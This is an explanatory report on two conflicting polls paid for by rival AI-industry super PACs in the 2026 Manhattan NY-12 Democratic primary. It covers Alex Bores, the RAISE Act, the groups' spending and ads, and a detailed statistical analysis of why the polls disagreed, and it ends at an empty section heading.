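# The rival AI super PAC polls of New York's 12th district Democratic primary, March 2026

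## The primary, the two AI groups and their spending by March 2026

New York's 12th congressional district, in the middle of Manhattan, held a Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 for the seat of retiring Representative Jerry Nadler. One contender, the state legislator Alex Bores, had sponsored a New York law that regulates the largest developers of artificial intelligence. Two national political groups, both with money from the AI industry, took opposite sides on his candidacy. By early March, they and their allies had spent about $2.55 million on the race, and each group had a poll of the race.

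Bores was narrowly first, with 20%, in the poll from Public First, the group supporting him, but third, with 11%, in the poll from Leading the Future, the group attacking him. Veronica Irwin compared the two polls in *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race*, an article in Transformer, an online publication about the politics of AI. She concluded that it was still very unclear what effect the spending was having, if any. The article is dated 10 March 2026 on Transformer's home page. A correction from the same day concerns a national fundraising figure and does not affect the New York numbers.

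### The district and the candidates

The district covers the Upper East Side, the Upper West Side and Midtown down to 14th Street (West Side Spirit, *Undecided Voters Hold Key in Crowded Race for Nadler Seat in Congress*, 2026). It is overwhelmingly Democratic (Nichols, *How a New York Primary Wound Up at the Center*, 2026), so whoever wins the Democratic primary can expect to win the general election in November. New York's primaries are closed, so only registered Democrats could vote in this one. There is no runoff, so with four serious candidates, a share well below half could be enough to win.

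Bores represents the Upper East Side in the State Assembly. He has a graduate degree in computer science and worked in the technology industry, including at the data company Palantir, before entering politics. His time at Palantir became the main line of attack against him. Micah Lasher, who went on to win the primary, also serves in the Assembly, representing the Upper West Side. Lasher is a former aide to Nadler and to former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Nadler had endorsed Lasher by March, and Bloomberg endorsed him on 12 March, two days after Irwin's article.

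Jack Schlossberg, an influencer and activist, is a grandson of President John F. Kennedy and had former House speaker Nancy Pelosi's endorsement. George Conway, a lawyer and former Republican, became known as a critic of Donald Trump during Trump's first term. He had registered as a Democrat only the year before, according to PoliticsNY's *Schlossberg, Bores see early strength in NY-12 Congressional primary* (2026).

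Prediction markets, where people bet on the outcome, had Lasher ahead by a wide margin, but neither group's poll had him in the lead. Irwin pointed out this mismatch and noted that a third poll, from Conway's campaign, resembled Leading the Future's much more than Public First's.

### The RAISE Act

The two groups entered the Manhattan race because of the RAISE Act, which New York adopted in 2025. The law applies only to the biggest AI companies, judged by how advanced their systems are and how much money they make, according to AI Directory's summary of a WIRED article. Those companies must publish safety plans for their models, follow them, and report serious safety incidents to the state.

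These duties are fairly modest and apply to few companies. Bores seems to have become a target because of the precedent the law set. Leading the Future wants one national set of rules and opposes AI regulation by individual states, and New York's law was among the first of its kind in the country. Transformer's *The AI midterm races to watch* called Bores the group's first target and suggested that the industry wanted to make an example of him. If so, the campaign against him was also aimed at legislators in other states who were considering similar bills.

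In an essay for The Nation, Bores (2026) recalled learning on 16 November 2025 that the group had singled him out and would spend "millions" against him. Three weeks later the figure was at least $10 million. That is a very large sum for one House primary, and hard to explain if only Nadler's seat was at stake.

### Leading the Future and Public First

Both groups work through super PACs, US political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate that spending with a candidate. The Federal Election Commission (FEC), which oversees federal campaign finance, calls them "independent expenditure-only political committees".

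Leading the Future started in the summer of 2025 with more than $100 million in backing. Its supporters include OpenAI president Greg Brockman, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale, and the AI search company Perplexity. It has one affiliate for Democratic races, Think Big, and one for Republican races, American Mission. Think Big ran the campaign against Bores. Leading the Future provided $24.5 million of the $25.03 million Think Big had raised by mid-October, according to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026). The remaining $500,000 or so came from the investor Ronald Conway.

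According to NOTUS's *This Democratic Primary Will Test if Voters Care About AI*, published just before the vote, the network was modeled on Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC, which helped defeat Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio in 2024. Josh Vlasto, a top adviser to Leading the Future, told NOTUS that the group supports a national framework that would create jobs, help the United States compete with China and include "strong guardrails" for children, users and communities. Its dispute with Bores was over who should regulate AI. Vlasto said in January that Bores's legislation would "hand AI oversight to Albany bureaucrats".

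Public First supports both state and federal AI regulation. Its co-founder Brad Carson is a former Democratic congressman. *Anthropic-funded group backs candidate attacked by rival AI super PAC* (Bellan, 2026) reported that the central organization, Public First Action, received $20 million from Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models. Public First Action funds super PACs, including Jobs and Democracy PAC, which supports Democrats and paid for the network's ads for Bores.

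Carson knew that his side had less money, but he told NOTUS that he expected to win with $50 million and 85% of public sentiment against $100 million and 15%. Polling gives him some support. Gallup found in 2025 that 80% of Americans favored AI safety even if it slowed development. It is much less certain whether that preference decides anyone's vote in a crowded primary. Lasher, for example, told voters in a June debate that he would handle AI regulation better than Bores because he had no big AI company backing him.

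Dream NYC, a super PAC outside the Public First network, also supported Bores. It had raised $402,510 by the end of March, including $290,000 from Daniel Ziegler, an Anthropic employee, according to its page in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026).

### The make-up of the $2.55 million

Irwin's total combines $1.95 million that the Leading the Future network spent against Bores with $602,208 spent to support him. All of it was independent expenditure, money spent to support or oppose a named candidate without coordinating with any campaign. Groups must report large independent expenditures to the FEC within a day or two, so Irwin could give recent figures.

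One of Think Big's filings, *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), lists $113,611 and $11,111 for digital advertising against Bores and $72,895 for direct mail. Vlasto signed it on 14 February, certifying under penalty of perjury that the spending was "not made in cooperation, consultation, or concert with" any candidate. Every payment went to Lantern Production Consultants, a Nevada firm, so the report does not show which websites carried the ads or who printed the mail. In May the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint with the FEC, accusing Think Big and American Mission of paying through shell companies to hide how they spend their money (*AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges*, 2026).

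The individual entries in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* add up as follows:

| Period | Think Big, against Bores | Jobs and Democracy PAC and Dream NYC, for Bores |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | $118,350 | none |
| January 2026 | $592,423 | none |
| February 2026 | $921,381 | $469,317 |
| 1 to 10 March 2026 | $317,272 | none |
| Total | $1,949,426 | $469,317 |

The left-hand total matches Irwin's figure of $1.95 million, but the right-hand total is about $133,000 below her figure of $602,208. Four entries from Jobs and Democracy PAC make up $467,985 of the right-hand total, and the only Dream NYC entry is for $1,332. Dream NYC probably spent most of the missing money, since it had spent $175,174 in all by the end of March, but the tracker's list does not confirm this.

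Think Big began in December and had been attacking Bores for about eleven weeks when the two pollsters started polling in late February. Spending in support of Bores began only in the middle of that month. On 19 February Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) described a $450,000 effort by Public First Action's Democratic arm as new. The largest single entry for Bores, $188,700, is dated 27 February, the last day of the Public First poll. The $317,272 that Think Big reported for March came after both polls had closed. Respondents had therefore been exposed to a long run of attacks and at most about two weeks of advertising in reply, with less than $2.55 million spent on either by then.

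The imbalance did not last. By the end of the race Jobs and Democracy PAC alone had far outspent Think Big.

### What the ads said

Think Big spent nearly $120,000 on a first attack ad in December and $326,000 on a second, for television and the internet, in late January. The second ad had little to do with AI. In it, Think Big alleged that Bores had made hundreds of thousands of dollars at Palantir "building and selling the tech for ICE, enabling ICE, and powering their deportations". Most of the candidates, including Bores, had called for abolishing ICE, the federal Immigration and Customs Enforcement agency, and Lasher spent that same weekend at protests against it in Minneapolis.

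Bores's campaign replied with a cease-and-desist letter that called the statements "false and defamatory". It also sent letters to the television stations, and complained that Think Big had placed the ad late on a Friday so that the stations could not pull it over the weekend. Bores said that he had never worked on Palantir's ICE contract, that he had refused to include immigration work in a Justice Department contract he did work on, and that he had left the company because of its dealings with ICE. His campaign added that a 2018 patent with his name on it covered software for reading banks' loan records. City & State's *Alex Bores vs. AI in NY-12* (2026) has the fullest account of the dispute.

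City & State's reporting does not fully support either side. Bores's time at Palantir overlapped with the ICE contract, and the controversy over that contract began well before he left. But the company's contract does not show that Bores himself was "powering" deportations, and City & State cited no evidence that he had worked on it.

Vlasto stood by the attack, accusing Bores of "years spent working inside the very systems he attacks" and demanding a full account of the work and the pay. The charge of hypocrisy was awkward for Leading the Future because Lonsdale, one of its backers, co-founded Palantir. Vlasto answered that Lonsdale had given to American Mission, the Republican affiliate, and not to Think Big.

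Bores told WIRED in November that he wanted to thank the super PAC for raising the issue of AI regulation, and by March he was saying that the attack ads were helping voters learn his name. A candidate under attack has every reason to say this, but he may have been right, since many voters did not yet know the state legislators in the race.

Later ads supporting Bores attacked the super PAC itself. Fortune (2026) reported that three of the five commercials in one break during an early June debate were about Bores. In the first, Think Big called him "bought and sold" by corporate interests. In another, a robotic voice said it was the AI super PAC that Trump's donors had built to destroy Bores. The third presented him as a champion of the working class.

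### What each side claimed, and the terms its poll used

Carson gave Irwin a statement to go with the Public First poll, saying that Leading the Future had spent nearly $2 million to smear Bores, "and the result is that he's leading the primary". Taken literally, this means the attacks backfired, but Carson may have meant only that they failed.

Leading the Future gave Transformer its numbers, but Irwin's article includes no statement from the group to compare with Carson's. Irwin wrote only that the group "would disagree". Vlasto's remarks in January were about Palantir and the RAISE Act, and his remarks to NOTUS in June were about national policy. No named speaker claims that the ads had pushed Bores down to 11%, though the Leading the Future poll is easy to read that way.

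Both surveys were sponsored polls, meaning that a campaign or group with a stake in the race paid for the work and could choose whether to publish the result. Sponsorship does not make the numbers false, but the public tends to see the polls that suit the sponsor and may never hear of the others. There is some doubt about who sponsored the Public First poll. Irwin wrote that Public First Action had shared it with Transformer, while a local news item, *2 Front Runners Emerge In Race To Represent UES In Congress*, credits a poll with the same leading figures to Dream NYC. Public Policy Polling's own document, *New York CD 12 Survey Results* (2026), names no sponsor.

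Both pollsters also described their respondents as likely voters, meaning people a pollster expects to vote, judging by past voting, stated intention or both. Because turnout in primaries is low, the judgment of who is likely to vote can affect a poll's result considerably, and two competent firms can judge this differently.

The margin of error is the range within which chance in drawing the sample would usually keep a poll's figure. At the customary 95% confidence, the formula for a simple random sample is

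margin of error = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the share giving a certain answer and n is the number of respondents. The poll for Conway's campaign provides an example. GQR's *Conway Competitive in U.S. House Democratic Primary* (2026) reports 500 respondents and a margin of 4.38 percentage points. Pollsters usually quote the largest possible margin, which occurs when p is one half, and 1.96 × √(0.25/500) does come to 0.0438. For a smaller share the margin is narrower. Bores had 11% in that poll, and putting 0.11 into the formula gives about 2.7 points either way, or a range from roughly 8% to 14%. The formula covers only the luck of the draw. If the people who pick up the phone differ from those who vote, or if the pollster has misjudged who will vote, the error can be much larger.

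## What the two polls asked and found

Public Policy Polling, a Democratic firm from North Carolina, ran the Public First poll. Leading the Future used Schoen Cooperman Research, a New York firm that had polled the race for the group earlier in February.

| | Public First poll | Leading the Future poll | Earlier Leading the Future poll |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollster | Public Policy Polling | Schoen Cooperman Research | Schoen Cooperman Research |
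| Who paid | Dream NYC or Public First Action | Leading the Future | Leading the Future |
| Dates in 2026 | 26 to 27 February | 22 to 25 February | 4 to 9 February |
| Likely voters | 608 | 300 | 300 |
| Margin of error | none in the document; about 4.0 points by the formula | 5.7 points | 5.7 points |
| Survey mode | 34% landline, 66% text message | not public | not public |
| Question wording | public | not public | not public |
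| Weighting | not public | not public | not public |
| Names on the list | four | the same four and several more | full list not public |
| Bores | 20% | 11% | 9% |
| Lasher | 19% | 6% | 8% |
| Schlossberg | 18% | 23% | 23% |
| Conway | 13% | 13% | 16% |
| Other candidates | no such option | 11% | 11% |
| Undecided | 30% | 36% | 33% |

The two late-February polls gave Conway the same share and were five points apart on Schlossberg. Most of the difference was in support for the two Assembly members, Bores and Lasher, who had a combined 39% in the Public First poll and 17% in the Leading the Future poll. Whatever caused this gap affected Lasher's share at least as much as Bores's.

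### How the Public First poll worked

Public Policy Polling's document contains the full questionnaire, so readers can follow the interview from start to finish. It also gives the percentage of respondents who chose each answer and a long set of crosstabs, tables that break the answers down by group.

The first question was about Donald Trump's performance as president. The second was whether respondents usually vote in Democratic primaries, in Republican ones, or do not usually vote in primaries. All 608 chose the Democratic option, so the firm must have dropped anyone who answered differently. The document shows no other test for likely voters. The firm may also have chosen its phone numbers from people with a record of voting in primaries, but it does not give the source of the numbers. A question about habits is a fairly weak test by itself, because people tend to overstate how often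 they vote.

The firm next asked two questions about Governor Kathy Hochul and Mayor Zohran Mamdani. It then asked whether respondents had a favorable or unfavorable opinion of Bores, Lasher, Conway and Schlossberg, in that order. After those questions, it named the four again in the same order and asked, "If the primary election was today, who would you vote for?" The order is not alphabetical, and the firm does not mention rotating the names.

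When asked whether they viewed each candidate favorably, 66% of respondents were not sure about Lasher, 56% about Bores, 44% about Conway and 40% about Schlossberg. They answered these questions before the vote question, so all of them had just heard or read the four names when they chose a candidate. Pollsters often ask for the vote first to avoid this kind of prompting. It is hard to know how much the order mattered here, but it could plausibly have helped the two less familiar candidates.

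The introduction to the vote question correctly stated that the candidates "include" these four, since several others were running. But the published answer options do not include "someone else", so a supporter of another candidate had to pick one of the four or answer "not sure". One such candidate was Nina Schwalbe, a health care activist who was still campaigning in mid-March.

Two questions about recent news of Bores came after the vote question, so they could not have influenced answers to it. The rest of the interview covered the 2025 mayoral election and personal details. Several of these questions take the form "If you are a woman, press 1", so the landline calls were almost certainly automated. The other two thirds of respondents answered by text message. The firm lists no calls to cell phones.

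The sample was old and highly educated. Forty percent of respondents were over 65, and 80% had at least a four-year college degree. Women made up 56%. The East Side and the West Side each accounted for 48%. Forty-seven percent of respondents had voted for Mamdani for mayor, and 45% for former governor Andrew Cuomo. The document does not mention weighting, which means counting some respondents more heavily than others so that the sample resembles the electorate. Most pollsters weight their results. If this firm did, these percentages describe the sample after adjustment, and the mix of people who answered could have been different.

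### Whether Bores was really ahead

The document gives no margin of error, but with 608 respondents the usual formula gives about 4.0 points for a share of 50% (1.96 × √(0.25/608)). For Bores's 20% share, the margin is 3.2 points, or roughly 17% to 23%.

The margin for a lead is different, because a lead depends on two shares that can both be wrong. When both come from the same sample, the formula is

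margin for a lead = 1.96 × √((p₁ + p₂ − (p₁ − p₂)²)/n)

where p₁ and p₂ are the two candidates' shares and n is the number of respondents. For Bores at 20% and Lasher at 19%, this comes to 5.0 points. The one-point lead could have been a lead of six points for Bores or of four for Lasher. His two-point lead over Schlossberg has a margin of 4.9 points, so that was not secure either. Only the seven-point lead over Conway, with a margin of 4.5, was clearly larger than chance would explain.

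The poll is therefore good evidence of a close race among three candidates, with Conway somewhat behind. Bores had the highest number, but only in that sense does the poll support Brad Carson's statement to Transformer that Bores was "leading the primary". Any weighting would somewhat widen the margins of error.

### Where Bores's support came from

In the crosstabs by neighborhood, Bores and Lasher each did well in the part of Manhattan he represented in the Assembly and poorly in the other. Bores had 30% on the East Side and 11% on the West Side, while Lasher had 8% on the East Side and 30% on the West Side. Schlossberg's support hardly varied, at 17% on the East Side and 19% on the West Side, which makes sense for a nationally known candidate with no local seat. Conway did better on the East Side, with 17%, than on the West Side, with 9%.

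Support for Bores also fell sharply with age. He had 31% among respondents aged 18 to 45, 22% among those aged 46 to 65, and 10% among those over 65. Lasher's support was much more even, between 17% and 22% in all three groups. Schlossberg's support rose with age, from 11% in the youngest group to 23% in the oldest. This is a little surprising, since he was campaigning as the candidate who could use social media to bring young people into the party.

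The widest relative gap was between the two survey modes, landline and text message. Among landline respondents, Bores came last with 7%, behind Schlossberg with 23%, Lasher with 21% and Conway with 18%. Among text respondents, he came first with 26%, eight points ahead of Lasher. He placed first overall only because of the text responses. His overall 20% is the average of the two results, weighted by group size: 0.34 × 7 + 0.66 × 26 = 19.5.

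Age and mode probably overlap a good deal, because older people are more likely to have a landline and to answer it. The firm did not publish the vote by age within each mode, so readers cannot tell whether Bores did badly on landlines only because the people who answered them were older.

Bores also did better among men, with 29% and an 11-point lead, than among women, where he had 13% and trailed Lasher, Schlossberg and Conway. He had 24% among homeowners and 15% among renters. His support differed little by mayoral vote, at 19% among Mamdani voters and 22% among Cuomo voters, even though the two groups disagreed strongly about Mamdani himself. Lasher and Schlossberg did slightly better with Mamdani voters, and Conway did twice as well with Cuomo voters.

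These subgroup figures are less precise than the full-sample results because each rests on only part of the sample. The document does not give group sizes, but its percentages imply about 182 respondents aged 18 to 45, 243 over 65, 292 on each side of Manhattan, 207 reached by landline and 401 by text. The margin of error for each group is about 5 to 7 points.

Bores's support differed by 21 points by age, 19 by neighborhood and 19 by survey mode, which exceeds the margins of error of about 8, 6 and 6 points for those comparisons. The three-point difference between Mamdani and Cuomo voters could be sampling error. The figures for the smallest groups are nearly useless. Among respondents with a high school education or less, Bores had no support and Schlossberg had 39%, but the group had only about 24 members. Even if one in ten such voters in the district supported Bores, a random sample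 of 24 would include none of those supporters about 8% of the time.

### What is known about the Leading the Future polls

Much less is public about Schoen Cooperman's late-February poll. The available information consists of its dates, sample size, margin of error and results, and some information about the list of candidates.

The firm interviewed 300 likely voters, about half as many as Public Policy Polling. Cost was probably not the reason for the small sample, since Leading the Future reported spending $13.35 million from January to March (*FEC Form 3X*, 2026). The margin of error of 5.7 points is what the formula for a simple random sample gives for 300 people, so it seems not to account for weighting.

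Schlossberg's ten-point lead over Conway is the poll's strongest result, since the margin of error for that lead is 6.7 points. Bores's third place is much less certain. He was two points behind Conway, with a margin of error of 5.5 points, and could easily have been second. His five-point lead over Lasher is only just larger than its margin of error of 4.6 points. In a sample of this size, Bores's 11% is about 33 people and Lasher's 6% is about 18. The undecided group, at 36%, was about as large as the support for Schlossberg and Conway combined.

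The list of candidates was longer than Public Policy Polling's. West Side Spirit reported on 14 March that several of the people on it had withdrawn. It named three candidates who were dropping out: the gay rights advocate Mathew Shurka, the financial executive Alan Pardee and the journalist Jami Floyd, whom it misidentified as "Jami Boyd". Cameron Kasky, an activist who had left the race on 14 January, was not on the list, so the pollster had at least removed people who had dropped out by then.

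Together the minor candidates had 11%, the same as Bores. The share held by those who withdrew is not public. Their supporters would have had to choose again, and because Bores trailed Conway by only two points, those second choices could have changed the order below Schlossberg. Shurka endorsed Bores after leaving the race and Floyd endorsed Schlossberg, but there is no way to know how many of their few supporters would have followed them.

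The earlier poll, from 4 to 9 February, also had 300 respondents and a very similar result. Schlossberg was at 23% in both. Conway went from 16% to 13%, Bores from 9% to 11%, and Lasher from 8% to 6%, while the undecided share rose from 33% to 36%. With samples this small, chance alone could produce these changes.

Schoen Cooperman's survey mode, question wording, question order, weighting and method of identifying likely voters are not public, though they would help in judging the two polls. Bores's support in the Public First poll was nearly four times as high among respondents reached by text as among those reached by landline, so a poll that relied heavily on one or the other could produce a very different number for him. It is also not known whether Schoen Cooperman's respondents had heard something about the candidates before they were asked for their vote.

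There are no public crosstabs either, so it isn't possible to check whether Bores was also strong on the East Side and among younger voters in Schoen Cooperman's sample, or weak everywhere. If he was strong in those groups, that would suggest his overall figure was low because the firm had reached a different mix of people. That explanation would fit less well if he was weak in every group.

This degree of secrecy is common for sponsored polls, but not every pollster in this race was so secretive. GQR's memo for Conway's campaign described how the firm reached respondents, drew them from the voter file (the official list of registered voters) and weighted their answers. Public Policy Polling's document falls between the two, with a complete questionnaire and crosstabs but nothing on weighting or the source of the phone numbers. Although publishing more does not make a poll more accurate,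 it makes the reasons for an odd result easier to find, and in this respect the Public First poll is considerably more useful than its rival.

### When the Leading the Future poll ended

A West Side Spirit article gives two end dates for Schoen Cooperman's second poll, 24 February in the text and 25 February in a photo caption. Both give 22 February as the start date.

The caption is more likely to be right. Its image is credited to "Schoen Cooperman for PAC Leading the Future", which suggests that the caption's writer was looking at material from the pollster. Published lists of polls of the race also give 25 February. The extra day doesn't affect the results, and either way the poll finished before Public Policy Polling started.

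### Who paid for the Public First poll

Transformer and West Side Spirit both attribute the Schoen Cooperman poll to Leading the Future. The sponsor of the Public First poll is less clear, because local outlets credited it to Dream NYC.

*2 Front Runners Emerge In Race To Represent UES In Congress*, a summary of an article from the local news site Patch, describes the same survey that Transformer received from Public First Action. According to the summary, Dream NYC published its poll on a Wednesday. The dates and the figures for Bores, Lasher, Schlossberg and the undecided match Public Policy Polling's. The only difference is that Patch reported 605 respondents instead of 608, which is probably a mistake and doesn't affect the margin of error.

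A second local report, Our Town's *Race for Congress* (2026), published on 26 March, attributed the poll to "Dreams NYC" and described the group as an opponent of Cuomo and former mayor Eric Adams in the mayoral race. This looks like a mix-up with DREAM (2025), a different organization whose name stood for "Don't Rank Evil Andrew for Mayor" and which campaigned against Cuomo in the 2025 mayoral primary. Dream NYC has a Washington address, and all the independent expenditures in its June filing supported Bores.

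Our Town also misreported Conway's share as 11%, when the pollster's document has 13%, and wrongly treated the poll as newer than the surveys from GQR and Leading the Future. On that basis it suggested that Conway had faded and that slightly fewer voters were undecided. But Public Policy Polling finished on 27 February, three days before GQR. All three polls took place within nine days, so the differences between them are not a trend.

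Dream NYC also appears to have been financially independent of the Public First network. Three individual donors gave all but $10 of what the group had raised by the end of March, according to Transformer's campaign finance tracker. Dream NYC's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers 1 April to 3 June, again lists only individual donors. Public First Action and Dream NYC could still have shared a poll, because the ban on coordination applies to working with candidates, not with other outside groups on the same side.

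The same filing lists no payment to Public Policy Polling, but a bill for a February poll would probably have been paid before April. Subtracting the spending from April onward from the filing's year-to-date totals leaves about $57,000 in operating costs for January through March. Operating costs usually include polling, and that amount would have covered an automated poll of this kind, so Dream NYC could have paid for it, though the totals do not show that it did.

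Dream NYC seems the more likely sponsor. Patch called the survey a Dream NYC poll and reported that the group had published it, whereas Transformer wrote only that Public First Action had "shared" the poll. These reports don't prove who paid, and the two groups may have split the cost. Which group paid matters little for judging the result, since both wanted Bores to win and had a reason to publicize a poll that put him first.

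## Why the two polls disagreed

Bores and Lasher together had 22 points more in the Public First poll than in the Leading the Future poll. In the Leading the Future poll, minor candidates had 11 points more than in the Public First poll, Schlossberg had 5 more, and the undecided share was 6 points larger. Conway's share was the same in both.

A full explanation therefore has to account for the difference in Lasher's share as well as Bores's. This is hard because some of the obvious explanations, such as the mix of text messages and landline calls, could lower Bores's share a good deal but would hardly change Lasher's.

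### Chance

Two polls of the same voters rarely match exactly, because each draws its own sample. The standard error measures how large such chance differences typically are. For the gap between two separate polls, the formula is

standard error of the gap = √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂)

where p₁ and p₂ are a candidate's shares in the two polls and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of respondents. If both polls measured the same opinion in the same way, the gap would stay within 1.96 standard errors about 95% of the time. For Bores the formula gives √(0.20 × 0.80/608 + 0.11 × 0.89/300) = 0.024, or 2.4 points, so his nine-point gap is 3.7 standard errors wide.

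| | Public First poll | Leading the Future poll | Gap in points | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bores | 20% | 11% | 9 | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Lasher | 19% | 6% | 13 | 2.1 | 6.2 |
| Schlossberg | 18% | 23% | 5 | 2.9 | 1.7 |
| Conway | 13% | 13% | 0 | 2.4 | 0 |
| Undecided | 30% | 36% | 6 | 3.3 | 1.8 |

Chance alone would produce a gap as wide as Bores's in about one in 5,000 pairs of polls, and one as wide as Lasher's almost never. It would produce a gap as wide as Schlossberg's in about one in 12 pairs, so that gap may be due to chance, as may the gap in the share of undecided voters.

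These tests assume simple random samples, but weighting makes a poll less precise. Pollsters express the loss as a design effect, the factor by which weighting multiplies the square of the standard error. Neither firm published one. Tavern Research, which polled the same primary in May, reported a margin of error of 4.1 points for 910 respondents. The formula for a simple random sample gives 3.2 points, which implies a design effect of about 1.6. With that design effect, the gap between the two polls would still be 2.9 standard errors for Bores and 4.9 for Lasher. Chance would become a reasonable explanation for the gap on Bores only if the design effect reached about 3.6, which would make the two samples only as precise as simple random samples of 170 and 84 people.

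The Public First poll was effectively a tie between Bores and Lasher, but the two polls do conflict on the order of Bores and Schlossberg. Bores was two points ahead of Schlossberg in one and 12 behind in the other, a 14-point difference with a standard error of 4.1 points.

### Survey mode

In the Public First poll, Bores had 7% among people reached by landline and 26% among those reached by text, so his total depended heavily on the mix of the two. The poll had about one landline respondent for every two by text. An even split would have given him 16.5%, behind Lasher with 19.5% and Schlossberg with 19%. So a fairly small change in how Public Policy Polling reached people could have eliminated the result Public First was publicizing.

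Bores would fall to 11% only if the share of landline respondents rose to about 79%. At that mix, Schlossberg would have 21% and Conway 17%, close to their results in the Leading the Future poll. But Lasher would have 20%, compared with 6% in that poll. He had 21% among landline respondents and 18% among text respondents, so no mix of the two could put him below 18%.

The telephone itself also probably did not affect Bores's result. Landline respondents gave nearly the same answers as respondents over 65. Schlossberg had 23% in both groups, Lasher had 21% on landlines and 19% among the over-65s, Conway had 18% and 16%, and Bores had 7% and 10%, with 31% undecided in both groups. Opinions of Governor Hochul and Mayor Mamdani also matched to within a few points. If nearly everyone who answered a landline was over 65, age could explain almost all of the difference between the modes, though the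 published crosstabs cannot confirm this.

Two other polls that used landlines and cell phones found different levels of support for Bores. Honan Strategy Group (2026) interviewed 300 likely voters from 16 to 22 April and had him at 19%, so telephone interviewing does not by itself produce a figure of 11%. But that poll was taken seven weeks after the two rival polls, and opinion could have changed by then. GQR polled at almost the same time as the rival polls and had Bores at 11%.

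Schoen Cooperman's survey mode is not public, so there is no good basis for attributing the polls' disagreement to it. If the firm relied on landlines, mode or respondents' age would be a plausible reason for Bores's low share, but that explanation would be much weaker if the firm reached most respondents by text message.

### The assumed electorate

The two firms may also have expected different people to vote. Age is the clearest example of how this could affect the results, because Bores's support was three times as high among respondents aged 18 to 45 as among those over 65. The table below applies the Public First poll's results for each age group to four electorates. The first row uses the age mix that Public Policy Polling reported, and the others are made up for illustration.

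| Aged 18 to 45 / 46 to 65 / over 65 | Bores | Lasher | Schlossberg | Conway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% / 30% / 40% | 20% | 19% | 18% | 13% |
| 20% / 25% / 55% | 17% | 19% | 19% | 14% |
| 40% / 30% / 30% | 22% | 20% | 17% | 12% |
| 0% / 0% / 100% | 10% | 19% | 23% | 16% |

Bores's figure in the second row is 0.20 × 31 + 0.25 × 22 + 0.55 × 10 = 17.2. Every row uses the same interviews, but this fairly modest change in the age mix moves Bores from a one-point lead to third place. A firm that expected an older electorate could have reported that result without doing anything improper.

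But age does not come close to explaining the whole gap. Bores would have 11% only if more than nine in ten voters were over 65, and even then Lasher would have 19%.

The neighborhood mix of the samples doesn't explain the disagreement either. Bores and Lasher had opposite patterns of support on the East Side and the West Side. A sample with too many people from one side would therefore have hurt one of them and helped the other, but the Leading the Future poll had both of them low.

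Lasher's share was below 11% in only three of the groups the firm reported: 8% among East Siders, 8% among Hispanic or Latino respondents, and 4% among the very small group of nonbinary respondents. No realistic reweighting by age, sex, race, education, housing, neighborhood or mayoral vote would bring his share down to 6%.

Reweighting Public Policy Polling's sample only changes how much each respondent counts. Schoen Cooperman may have reached people of the same ages and from the same neighborhoods who paid less attention to local politics. A difference in how strictly the two firms screened for likely voters could have that effect, but their screens cannot be compared because Schoen Cooperman's is unknown.

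Asking people whether they will vote is probably not enough to identify who will. When AARP (2026), the advocacy group for older Americans, asked 416 people in its own survey of the primary, 79% said they were almost certain to vote and another 17% said very likely. With 96% giving one of the top two answers, the question hardly separates voters from nonvoters. Records of past voting are usually a better guide, though they can miss people whom a new candidate draws into a primary.

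### The names on the list

The longer list of candidates in the Leading the Future poll seems a promising explanation for the disagreement, because the minor candidates' 11% is half of the 22 points that Bores and Lasher were missing.

If the minor candidates had been left off the list and their supporters had split among the four main candidates in proportion to each one's existing support, the four's combined share would have risen from 53% to 64%. Bores would have risen from 11% to 13%, Lasher from 6% to 7%, Conway from 13% to 16% and Schlossberg from 23% to 28%. The gap between the polls would have shrunk by only two points for Bores and one point for Lasher, and Schlossberg's lead would have grown.

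Even if all of those supporters had chosen Bores or Lasher, the two would have had 28% together, 11 points below their total in the Public First poll. Some would instead have chosen Schlossberg or Conway, or said they were undecided.

Hart Research Associates' *NY 12 CD Primary Survey* (2026) polled 404 voters from 9 to 13 March. It counted support for Nina Schwalbe and for "other candidate" separately, and also counted undecided voters who leaned toward someone. Schlossberg had 22%, Bores 19%, Lasher 14%, Conway 10% and Schwalbe 4%. Bores therefore did about as well as in the Public First poll, even though respondents could choose Schwalbe or another candidate. A long list with many minor names might still have lowered his support by a few points, but it does not convincingly explain most of the difference.

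### Familiarity with the candidates

Hart Research Associates also reported results for voters familiar with all four major candidates. Among these voters, Bores had 38%, Lasher 24% and Schlossberg 16%, compared with 19%, 14% and 22% among all voters. A poll that reached more attentive voters, or made its respondents more aware of the candidates' names, could therefore overstate support for both Assembly members, Bores and Lasher.

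The Public First poll may have done the latter, because its respondents gave their opinions of the four main candidates before they chose one. On landlines, only 17% viewed Lasher favorably, yet 21% then chose him, so at least four points of his landline support came from people who had not just said they viewed him favorably. That is only about eight people, so the evidence is weak, but it is what one would expect if some respondents were picking a name they had just heard.

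There is also evidence that familiarity is not a complete explanation. In the same poll, 40% of text respondents had an opinion of Lasher, compared with 23% of landline respondents, but text respondents were no more likely to vote for him. In Hart Research Associates' results, the voters who knew all four candidates may also have differed from the rest in age, education or neighborhood, so their preference for Bores does not show that telling other voters about him would lead them to prefer him too.

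A poll in another New York primary shows how much the way pollsters ask a question can change the result. NRCC's *NEW POLL* (2025), a statement from the House Republicans' campaign committee, reproduces a local article on a Democratic primary poll in the 17th district, north of the city. When the pollster used a shorter list of names with biographies, Peter Chatzky led with 27% and the number of undecided voters fell significantly. The pollster changed the list and the biographies together, so the result does not show how much each mattered. The committee also had a reason to publicize the poll, since it wanted to run against Chatzky and portray him as a radical.

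Public Policy Polling gave respondents four names but no biographies, and names alone are a much weaker prompt. Question order alone seems unlikely to have added 22 points to the combined support for Bores and Lasher. It could have contributed along with a more attentive sample, but that depends partly on what Schoen Cooperman asked before its own vote question, which is not public.

### The poll for George Conway's campaign

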